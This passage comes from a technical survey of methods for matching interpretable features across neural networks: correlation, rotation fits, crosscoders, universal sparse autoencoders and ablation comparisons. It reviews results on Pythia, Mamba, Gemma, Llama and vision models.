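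The correlation depends on the sample of text. If the sample has no words like "coffin", a latent for coffee and a latent for the letters "coff" can have a correlation close to 1. The method also needs activations on the same tokens, so it works best when both networks use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Like a label score, a correlation depends only on what activates the latents, not on how either network uses them.

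### Fitting a map between the spaces

The second method is easiest to see when both networks have two dimensions. Suppose A's activations are (2, 0) on "espresso" and (0, 1) on "tennis", while B's are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). A clockwise quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (y, −x), maps both of B's vectors to A's. It also maps B's coffee direction, (0, 1), to A's, (1, 0), so their cosine rises from 0 to 1. To test the map, the team needs a token it didn't use for the fit. If B's activations on "latte" are (−0.5, 1), the map predicts (1, 0.5) for A.

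No rotation fits real activations perfectly, so researchers choose the one with the smallest squared error. Let each row of $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the two networks' activations on the same token. The orthogonal Procrustes method then finds

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \; \|X_B R - X_A\|^2$$

The condition $R^\top R = I$ restricts the search to rotations and reflections. Dropping it allows any linear map, including one between spaces of different sizes.

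A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so if one fits well, the activations of both networks form nearly the same shape. A linear map can also stretch and skew, so a good fit is weaker evidence. Suppose B's activations on "tennis" were (−0.05, 0) instead of (−1, 0). The quarter turn would give (0, 0.05), far from A's (0, 1), and the team would notice the mismatch. A linear map could multiply the 0.05 by 20 and fit perfectly, although the tennis signal in B may be too weak for later layers to use.

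A linear map can also fit simply because it is flexible. If 768 numbers represent each token, the map can usually reproduce any target exactly on 768 tokens, even random numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that agreement under such flexible maps can become almost trivial on a finite sample. It argues that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until its proponents specify which differences between networks they will ignore.

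Even a rotation that does well on new tokens can map the coffee direction incorrectly, because the fit minimises the total error over all tokens. If coffee appears on one token in ten thousand, an error in its direction adds little to that total. The team therefore has to check the coffee latents directly after applying the map. It could also map only the part of the space that a task depends on. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) pilots this idea by looking for small subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for a task and that independently trained networks share.

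### From neurons to dictionaries

Researchers first looked for matches among neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues correlated neurons between image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Some neurons had a clear counterpart in the other networks, while others had none. Sometimes a group of neurons spanned a subspace that recurred across networks even though the individual neurons did not, as with the unstable latents in Gerasimov's dictionaries.

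In their 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular angle, in several image classifiers with different designs. They called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Curve detectors are also easy to recognise, unlike a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers who collect examples by eye will probably overestimate how much networks have in common.

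In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. They found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart active on the same inputs. The models could still share many features, because networks that store features in superposition can mix the same features into neurons differently. Bricken's team therefore compared the dictionaries of two small language models rather than relying on neurons.

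### A Transformer and a Mamba model

Those two models had the same design, but Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two networks with different designs in *Towards Universality*. Pythia-160M is a Transformer, in which each token can draw directly on earlier ones. Mamba-130M carries information forward in a running summary that it updates at every token. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents for each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, and ran 1 million tokens through both networks. They then recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any latent in any Mamba layer.

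With almost 590,000 candidates, some correlation will be fairly high by luck. Wang's team estimated this effect using random dictionaries with the same number of latents, and the same number active at once, as the Mamba dictionaries. For an upper limit, they looked for matches in a Pythia model trained from another seed, and in new dictionaries for the same Pythia model.

| Where the partner came from | Average highest correlation |
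|---|---|
| Random dictionaries | Below 0.20 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia from another network seed | 0.725 |
| Same Pythia, another dictionary seed | 0.806 |

Changing only the dictionary produces most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1. Changing the network's seed as well lowers the average correlation by another 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.04. For more than 60% of Pythia latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best one in the other Pythia model. The search in Mamba had a slight advantage because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates.

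The correlations behind the 0.681 average varied widely. Over a quarter of the Pythia latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but others had no close match. Wang and colleagues read some of the pairs and found that complexity affected the score. Simple latents, such as one for the phrase "more or less", had strongly correlated partners. More abstract ones, such as a latent for the concept of being, could have a related partner and still score low. A single threshold for "the same feature" would therefore favour simple features.

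Matching features also tended to be at similar relative depths. A latent in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The circuits matched less closely. Mamba has induction circuits similar to those in Transformers, but it often writes information about a token into its running summary at the next token's position.

The random dictionaries in this experiment control for chance matches, but not for matches that would appear without training. Pythia and Mamba use the same tokenizer, and Heap's experiments showed that even a network with random weights has directions that respond to single words. A latent active only on "coffee" could therefore have an almost perfect match in an untrained network. Comparing Pythia with a randomised Mamba would show how many of the correlations above 0.95 can arise without training.

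### Whether the latents have the same arrangement

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the directions of two networks' latents have the same arrangement, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other. They paired each latent with the one most correlated with it in the other network, then compared the distances between latents in one network with the distances between their matches in the other.

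Suppose the distances in A are 0.6 between coffee and tea, 1.3 between tea and law, and 1.4 between coffee and law, and the corresponding distances in B are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.4. The distances come in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. This comparison doesn't require a map between the two spaces, because rotating a network's space leaves all its distances unchanged. Lan's team also used a second measure, which reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions and finds the linear combinations that correlate best. It allows for stretching as well as rotation, so high scores are easier to reach.

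Lan and colleagues applied both measures to eight pairs of language models, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B. As a baseline, they paired the latents at random and recomputed the score. For groups of related latents, such as those active on words for emotions, they used two baselines, shuffling the pairs within the group and drawing random groups of the same size. They report high similarity between middle layers and for several groups of related concepts.

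The scores cover only latents that passed several filters. Lan's team dropped pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs that shared at least one word among their five most activating tokens. In the main results, they also dropped cases where several latents had the same partner. The first filter raised the scores considerably. Excluding pairs that probably aren't counterparts is reasonable, but the result then supports a claim about how matched latents are arranged, not about what share of a dictionary has a match. A random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat, because it would score worse than a correct one even if the two arrangements were only loosely alike.

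### A forum result about rotations

A LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, makes the much more definite claim that latents match across networks once one corrects for an unknown random rotation. Its author, independent researcher Jordan McCann, gives the details in a preprint, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026). He tested a toy network for matching brackets and nine Pythia-70M models from different seeds.

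McCann first applied one network's dictionary to another network's activations and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. In Pythia, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. After he rotated the second network's activations with the Procrustes method, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations had the statistical properties of random ones. This is good evidence that a dictionary's raw directions don't carry over between seeds.

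McCann also trained a separate dictionary for each Pythia model and matched their decoder directions without any rotation. The matches were surprisingly close in the intermediate layers, where at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.5 and the cosine of the best match averaged 0.91–0.93. He concludes that the decoder directions agree and only the encoders fail to transfer.

But if B's space is a randomly rotated version of A's, B's coffee direction should be unrelated to A's before the correction. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine below 0.2, so something other than shared features must have produced raw cosines above 0.9.

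One possible explanation is that every dictionary started with the same random directions and training moved them only a little. The dictionaries would then match closely whatever the networks had learned. This is plausible because *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction converges long before decoder directions do, in a small arithmetic network and in Pythia models including the 70M version. When reconstruction had levelled off, dictionaries from different seeds still agreed no better than random ones. McCann doesn't report which seeds his dictionaries used, so this explanation is untested, but retraining them from different seeds would settle it.

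The improved reconstruction is also weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. On the toy network, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations had an explained variance of 0.94–0.98, close to the 0.976–0.990 that the rotation achieved. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct data well even when the right latents are not active on the right tokens.

McCann's comparison of activity is more informative. He ran one Pythia dictionary on activations from the network it was trained on and on rotated activations from another network, then correlated each latent's activity between the two. The average correlation was 0.25–0.44, compared with 0.01–0.08 without the rotation. Depending on the layer, 15–51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation therefore recovers part of the correspondence between latents, but the activity of many latents still differs between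 the two networks.

Lan and colleagues paired latents by activity, following Bricken's team, and chose measures that a rotation doesn't affect. The post's criticism therefore doesn't apply to their comparison, although the post also says that earlier research, including Lan's, relied on decoder cosines.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader kind of universality in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence concerns whole activation spaces, not individual features.

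The main test uses a vision model to process pictures and a language model to process their captions. For each picture, the experimenter lists the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's space and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in the language model's space. The neighbour overlap is the share of items that appear on both lists, averaged over all the pictures. It doesn't depend on either network's coordinates. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses it as a main measure for networks that predict the results of actions.

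Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global alternative. For each network, it builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of items, then compares the two complete tables. Huh's team found that alignment between networks rose with capability.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this rise comes from the size of the networks. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated activations, and the score grows with the number of dimensions per item. The main test used 1,024 items and had up to 8 dimensions per item. Chance neighbour overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the number of dimensions. Depth adds a second bias because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and the best chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs.

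Their correction repeatedly shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and each time recomputes the final score, including the search for the best pair of layers. The value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero. If that value is 0.4 and the observed score is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

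The dispute continues. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order the different criteria for alignment in a single lattice. On their account, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, a criterion near the bottom. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap compares the identities of nearby items, while CKA compares degrees of similarity, so the contrast between them doesn't show that locality is what matters.

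Another objection comes from untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. So a high CKA needn't come from learning, but the trained models may still agree for different reasons than the untrained ones. Untrained networks could agree because they all pass on the identity of each word, and trained networks because they group words with similar meanings.

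Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement between networks doesn't by itself show what either of them represents. If networks A and B each have a latent that is active on both "coffee" and "coffin", even a perfect match between the latents doesn't show whether they are flawed coffee features or represent something broader.

Landau and Keren think that an answer requires knowing what the rest of the system uses an internal state for. Without that, they say, the evidence supports only the conclusion that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

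Results about whole spaces give the coffee team only indirect evidence. A and B could both place "espresso" near "latte" even if one or both lacked a separate coffee direction. To find out whether each network has one, the team still has to match individual latents.

### Shared text, tokenizers and designs

Latents in two networks may match because the networks learned from the same text, received it split up in the same way, or had designs that favour the same solution. The comparisons above differ in which of these causes they rule out.

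| Comparison | Training data | Tokenizer | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, two small language models | Same | Same | Same |
| Wang and colleagues, two Pythia models | Same, in a different order | Same | Same |
| Wang and colleagues, Pythia and Mamba | Same collection | Same | Different |
| Lan and colleagues, Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 | Not public | Same | Similar |
| Gröger and colleagues, vision and language models | Mostly different | None in common | Different |

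The Pythia and Mamba result therefore makes architecture an unlikely explanation for most of the matches, but shared text and a shared tokenizer remain possible ones. If the training text often mentions coffee and mornings together, both networks may learn a latent for breakfast drinks. The networks would still share that feature, but the team would be wrong to expect it in a network trained on different text.

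Vision and language models have much less in common, which makes their neighbour overlap more impressive, but some pairs are more independent than others. The vision models in Gröger's test include CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, so language directly shaped its activations. Others, such as DINOv2, learned from pictures alone. The test items are also pictures with human captions, and agreement may be lower for subjects that people rarely photograph or describe.

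To separate the possible causes of a matching coffee feature, the team could train networks of the same design on two collections of text with no documents in common, then repeat the comparison with a different tokenizer. Changing the tokenizer makes activations harder to correlate, because one network may process "espresso" as a single token and the other as two. The team could instead correlate each latent's highest activation within a whole word or sentence.

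### Fine-tuned copies of one network

All these comparisons assume that each network started from its own random weights, but many downloadable models did not. Developers often take a trained base network and train it further, for example to turn it into a chat assistant. The copy starts with all the base network's features, along the same directions and in the same coordinates.

Matching is easier when the two networks have a common ancestor. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported on the Alignment Forum in 2024 that dictionaries usually transfer between base models and their chat versions. Between Pythia models trained from different seeds, dictionaries failed to transfer in most layers until McCann applied a rotation. If one network's dictionary works on another without any map, that is a sign that the two have a common ancestor.

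Two versions of the same network may not share coordinates if enough training separates them. McCann compared a Pythia model at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one training run. In the layer he tested, a dictionary from one stage failed on the other, with an explained variance of −0.86, and a rotation raised this to 0.73. The size of the rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between a direction and its rotated version, compared with about 0 for a random rotation. He tested only one pair of stages and stresses that the result needs further study.

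The same match means something different for copies than for separately trained networks. If ten chat models descend from one base model and all have its coffee feature, there are ten occurrences of the feature, but only one training run is known to have produced it. The ten models are good evidence that the feature survives fine-tuning, but hardly better evidence than the base model alone that language models in general learn it.

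Networks can also be related indirectly, when one learns from another model's output. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, another pair in Lan's study, to imitate a larger model's predictions. The two have separate weights, so their coordinates can differ, but part of what they learned came from the larger model. Before the coffee team counts A and B as two independent cases, it should check whether either started from the other's weights, whether both started from a third model's weights, and whether either learned from another model's output.

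## Learning one dictionary for several networks

The coffee team trained a separate dictionary for each of its two models, then looked for matching latents. It could instead train one dictionary on both models. Each latent would have one entry number and two directions, one for A's activations and one for B's. The latent would represent a kind, and its two directions would represent the occurrences in A and B, so the team wouldn't have to match anything afterwards. But training gives every latent two directions whether or not the networks share the feature, so the team would still have to find out which latents describe a real kind.

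### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations together. The sets can come from different layers or different networks. For two networks that process the same text, the encoder adds up what it reads from both:

$$f_i = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i^A \cdot x^A + w_i^B \cdot x^B + \beta_i\bigr)$$

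Here $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two networks' activations on the same token. Latent $i$ has a single coefficient $f_i$, which multiplies the direction $d_i^A$ in the reconstruction of A and $d_i^B$ in the reconstruction of B. Training minimises

$$\|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \bigl(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\bigr)$$

In the ordinary autoencoder every direction has length one. In a crosscoder the lengths can vary, and they carry information. If A has a feature that B lacks, a direction for B would only add to the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative norm compares the two lengths:

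$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^B\| - \|d_i^A\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|, \|d_i^B\|)}\right)$$

Suppose the coffee latent's directions have length 1 in A and 0.9 in B. Its relative norm is ½(1 − 0.1), or 0.45. A latent for A's internal product code, with lengths 1 and 0.05, has a relative norm of 0.025. Under a common rule, latents with relative norms between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared, those below 0.1 are specific to the first network, and those above 0.9 are specific to the second. The coffee latent is therefore shared, and the product-code latent is specific to A.

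The lengths also depend on how large each network's activations are overall. If B's activations were twice as large, the coffee latent's length in B would roughly double, to 1.8, and its relative norm would rise to 0.72, outside the shared range. The team should therefore scale both networks' activations to a common size before training.

Adding the two lengths in the penalty was a deliberate choice. The alternative is to join the two directions into one long vector and penalise its length. For a latent with lengths 1 and 0.1, cutting the shorter one to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the length of the joined vector only from 1.005 to 1. The sum therefore favours latents that belong to one network much more strongly.

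Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms in the two models fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the specific latents were hard to interpret. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts from the base model in a new way.

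### A separate encoder for each network

A crosscoder computes one coefficient from both networks, so its coefficients can't show whether A and B would each activate the latent on their own. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each network its own encoder. At each training step they pick one network at random, encode its activations on a batch of images, and use the resulting coefficients to reconstruct the activations of every network. If they pick A, the loss is

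$$\sum_m \bigl\| X^m - f^A(X^A)\, D^m \bigr\|$$

where $X^m$ holds network $m$'s activations, $D^m$ holds its directions, and $f^A$ is A's encoder, which is of the TopK type. A latent lowers this loss most if what it reads from A also predicts the activations of the others.

A shared dictionary with 6,144 latents was trained on the final layers of three vision models. ViT had learned to classify labelled pictures, SigLIP to match pictures with text, and DINOv2 from pictures alone. For every pair of models, encoding one model's activations and reconstructing the other's from them explained some of the variance, though less than reconstructing the same model's activations. The most important latents included ones for the colour yellow, thin wiry objects, bolts and the faces of animals in a group.

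To measure how widely the models share a latent, Thasarathan's team counted how often it was active in each. If $p_m$ is the share of its activation events that come from model $m$, and there are $M$ models, its firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\ln M} \sum_m p_m \ln p_m$$

With three models, a latent that is active 100 times in each scores 1. A latent active 100 times in two models and never in the third scores ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63, and a latent active in only one model scores 0. The measured scores peaked at 1 and at about 0.6. More than 1,000 latents were at the upper peak, and few scored below 0.2. Some of the low scorers were active only in DINOv2, including latents for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

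Firing entropy does not depend on which images activate a latent, so a latent could score 1 even if the three models never activated it on the same image. The co-fire proportion measures this overlap as the share of a latent's activation events in one model that occur on patches where the latent is active in all the models. If a latent is active on 100 patches in each model but only 30 of those patches are common to all the models, the proportion is 0.3. The proportion exceeded 0.5 for roughly the 100 most important latents, but the overall figures were only 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP, so a latent can be active equally often in each model but largely on different patches.

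Thasarathan and colleagues also found that latents that often fire in all three models at once contribute more to the reconstruction. Among latents with at least 1,000 joint activations, the correlation was 0.89. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured. A latent that is active on more patches has more chances to fire in all three models at once, and it also has a higher average activation, which raises its measured importance.

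### How training can create a shared latent

Suppose model A has separate features for coffee and tea, while model B has only one for hot drinks. On the token "espresso", A's coffee direction and B's hot-drinks direction are both active. A crosscoder can reduce the reconstruction error in both models with a single latent that reads coffee from A and writes both A's coffee direction and B's hot-drinks direction. If both directions have length 1, the relative norm is 0.5 and the latent counts as shared, even though B has no coffee feature.

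Crosscoders trained on several layers of one network seem to have a similar problem. *fmxcoders* found that their decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, although on average only one or two layers effectively drove a latent's activation. The norms show where a latent helps with reconstruction, but they don't establish that every layer, or every network, represents the same property.

The dictionary's limited size further favours shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two networks lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is favoured over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in a single network. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a latent specific to one network can compete only by covering more cases. In small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones,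 and many responded to unrelated things. On artificial data, the difference appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 true features but not with 4,096 latents for 450.

Their remedy sets aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for what the two models have in common. These latents have the same direction in both models, and their penalty is only 10–20% of the usual one, so they can be active often. The model-specific latents then became less active and easier to interpret. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) similarly forces 6% of its latents to be shared between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Both methods suit networks with a common ancestor, because the coordinates of such networks largely agree.

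Thasarathan's team compared their joint dictionary with dictionaries trained on each vision model alone. After one-to-one matching, only 23% of the latents for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT had a cosine above 0.5 with their partner. The team takes this as a sign that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training can miss. That may be right, but their baseline was random directions. A second separate dictionary for the same model, trained from another seed, would also lack many of the first one's latents, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall this explains. Some of the remaining latents could also be mixtures, such as one that stands for coffee in A and hot drinks in B.

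### How training can hide a shared feature

The reverse error matters most to researchers who use crosscoders to find out what fine-tuning added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They showed two ways the penalty on activity can make a latent look specific to the chat model when the base model has the feature too.

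One is complete shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty reduces a latent's weak contribution in one model to zero. Suppose the coffee feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the latent contributes an amount $c$ towards a signal of strength $s$, the error and penalty together are $(s - c)^2 + \lambda c$. This is smallest at $c = s - \lambda/2$, or at $c = 0$ if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent contributes 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The relative norm is then 1, as if the base model had no coffee feature.

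The other is latent decoupling, in which two latents replace one. A shared coffee latent with length 1 in each model, active at strength 1, has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. The crosscoder can instead use one latent with lengths 1 and 0 and another with lengths 0 and 1. Both are active on the same tokens, and together they give the same reconstruction and the same 2λ penalty, so the loss is equal either way. With the split pair, a researcher who reads the lengths would report that fine-tuning removed one feature and added another. Computing the penalty from the two directions joined into one long vector would reduce the shared latent's penalty to 1.41λ and so favour it, but would weaken the pressure that produces latents specific to one model.

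Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their crosscoder, each with a base-only and a chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Not all of the pairs were pure artefacts, since in about 60% of them the two latents were mainly active in different contexts. This suggests that the models represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different texts.

Their test, latent scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only latent and asks how much of its chat direction is present in the base model's activations. It finds the multiplier that fits best over all tokens $t$:

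$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \bigl\| \beta f_t\, d^{\text{chat}} - x_t^{\text{base}} \bigr\|^2$$

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio of the base model's value to the chat model's is near 0 for a latent that is really chat-specific and near 1 for a shared one. For example, if a coffee latent is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and the coffee direction is present at strength 1 on all 100 in the chat model and on 70 in the base model, the ratio is 0.7. The researchers distinguish complete shrinkage from decoupling by repeating the test separately on the dictionary's reconstruction and on the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct. The missing coffee signal is in the unreconstructed part after complete shrinkage, and in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents supply it.

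They ran the test on five pairs of models and counted a latent as falsely specific if its ratio was above 0.6. They also tried a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the penalty on activity with a limit on how many latents can be active.

| Models compared | Specific latents, activity penalty | Of these, false | Specific latents, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
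| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, two reasoning models | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The columns count only latents specific to the more fine-tuned model. BatchTopK does better because two half-latents for coffee take up two places in the budget, while a shared latent takes up one. It also doesn't penalise the lengths directly, so a weak direction in the base model can survive. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 of its latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under the activity penalty, so its smaller counts don't mean it found fewer real differences.

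BatchTopK still favours shared latents because it ranks all latents by their combined contribution to both models. Minder's team tried to remove this bias by giving each model a separate budget. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of truly chat-specific ones didn't rise. Their experiments covered only the middle layers of fairly small models. They also stress that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that is now active on different texts.

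This kind of splitting can still happen with separate encoders. Suppose A's encoder activates latent 12 on coffee, B's encoder activates latent 900, and each latent has a coffee direction in both models. Every reconstruction can then be perfect, including those from one model to the other. But latent 12 never fires when B is encoded, so its firing entropy is 0. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an example of one shared feature assigned to two different latents and concludes that the loss needs an extra term to guarantee alignment.

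### Networks with different designs

Until recently, researchers mostly used crosscoders to compare a network with its own fine-tuned copy. Extending them to separately trained networks is harder, and a familiar check stops working. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared an ordinary five-layer language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. They found that a standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though each latent's two directions, one per model, had a cosine near zero, and concluded that the crosscoder overestimates sharing.

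That may be true, but this evidence doesn't show it. Chaudhari's team trained both models from scratch, so even a perfectly shared feature should have a cosine near zero between its directions in the two models. In their improved version, the latents set aside as shared have cosines near 1, but only because the method gives them the same direction in both models. This version found 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. These counts depend heavily on the relative-norm cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, since the norms didn't form three clear groups.

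Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, countered the bias towards sharing differently, by reserving some latents for each model and fixing those latents' directions in the other model at zero. On artificial data this recovered more of the features that only one model had, but it also assigned more shared features to the reserved latents. They accept this trade-off because a safety auditor can discard false alarms later but can't examine a difference that the method missed.

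Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B. One of the latents reserved for Qwen controls alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party, and one of those reserved for Llama controls American exceptionalism. Because reserving a latent for one model makes it specific to that model by design, they needed a separate test of exclusivity. They fitted a linear map between the models' activations, used it to transfer each latent's direction to the other model, steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The political latents got the highest possible score for exclusivity. However, a map fitted to ordinary text can miss a rare direction, and they treat the score as a proxy.

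The party-alignment latent appeared in all three dictionaries trained from different seeds, and the American latent appeared in two of them. Most reserved latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken also limit their claim to how the models represent concepts. Llama may well encode information about party alignment, but it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

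### Checking a joint latent

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that joint dictionaries such as Thasarathan's align concepts only by entry number, while each model keeps its own version of each concept. A shared entry number is not evidence that two features are of the same kind, so the features with that number in networks A and B must also be shown to be similar.

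Reconstruction across networks is evidence for a shared dictionary only to the extent that it improves on a plain linear map between the networks' activations. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models. Reconstructing one model's activations from another's latents explained 0.726 of the variance on average, compared with 0.610 for a linear map with no dictionary.

Its tests of the individual latents are more informative. When the researchers paired each latent with a random one that was active about equally often, the correlation between models fell to about 0. They also predicted one model's latent activations from another's. Rescaling the same latent's activation in the other model explained 0.69–0.74 of the variance, while maps that could combine many latents explained 0.66–0.70. For this dictionary, then, a shared entry number is evidence that two latents correspond.

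To test a coffee latent, the team should encode A's and B's activations separately on text that wasn't used for training, and check whether the latent is active on the same tokens for both. The text should include near misses such as "tea" and "coffin". A Universal Sparse Autoencoder makes this easy because each network has its own encoder. A crosscoder adds the two networks' contributions together, but the team can compare $w_i^A \cdot x^A$ and $w_i^B \cdot x^B$ before they are summed. If A's contribution is high only on coffee and B's is also high on tea, the latent has joined two different features.

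A dictionary trained on B alone is a more independent control, because its training objective does not favor agreement with A. The joint latent's direction for B is already in B's coordinates, so the team can compare it with this dictionary without fitting a map. Comparing directions alone would still not catch the hot-drinks mistake, since B's own dictionary could contain that same direction. The separate latent also has to be active on the same tokens as A's coffee latent. If the team finds no counterpart, it should retrain B's dictionary from other seeds before concluding that the feature is an artifact of joint training.

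Joint training is the better choice for finding differences between related networks, such as a base model and its chat version. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through snapshots of one training run. Joint training also suits a team that wants one label to apply to several networks, or that finds too few matching features because separately trained dictionaries differ randomly. In the *SharedSAE* comparison, the best matches across separately trained dictionaries had a median correlation of only 0.44.

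Learning a separate dictionary for each network and matching the features afterwards is better when the claim is that networks A and B each learned a coffee feature on their own. This method may miss some real counterparts, but the matches it finds can't come from a loss that rewarded agreement.

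## Testing whether matched features have the same effect

Suppose two of the coffee team's dictionaries for model A each have a coffee latent, and the directions of these latents have a cosine similarity of 0.98. They match by the usual threshold of 0.7. But the first latent is active on "coffee", "espresso" and "latte", and the second only on "coffee". Ablating the first removes A's coffee signal from all three words, while ablating the second removes it only from "coffee", so the two edits produce different models.

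### Comparing two ablations

Li measured how often matched latents have the same effect in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Let $h$ be the activations at the layer where the dictionaries were trained, $a_i$ what latent $i$ contributes to every token there, and $g$ the rest of the network. Ablating the latent changes the output by

$$\delta_i = g(h - a_i) - g(h)$$

Ablating its match $j$, from a dictionary with another seed, changes the output by $\delta_j$. The output error compares the two changes over a set of images:

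$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta_j - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2}$$

The error is 0 if the two ablations do exactly the same thing and 1 if the second does nothing. If the second has the same effect at half or one and a half times the strength, the error is 0.25. Li chose 0.25 as the highest error that passes before measuring the three main settings.

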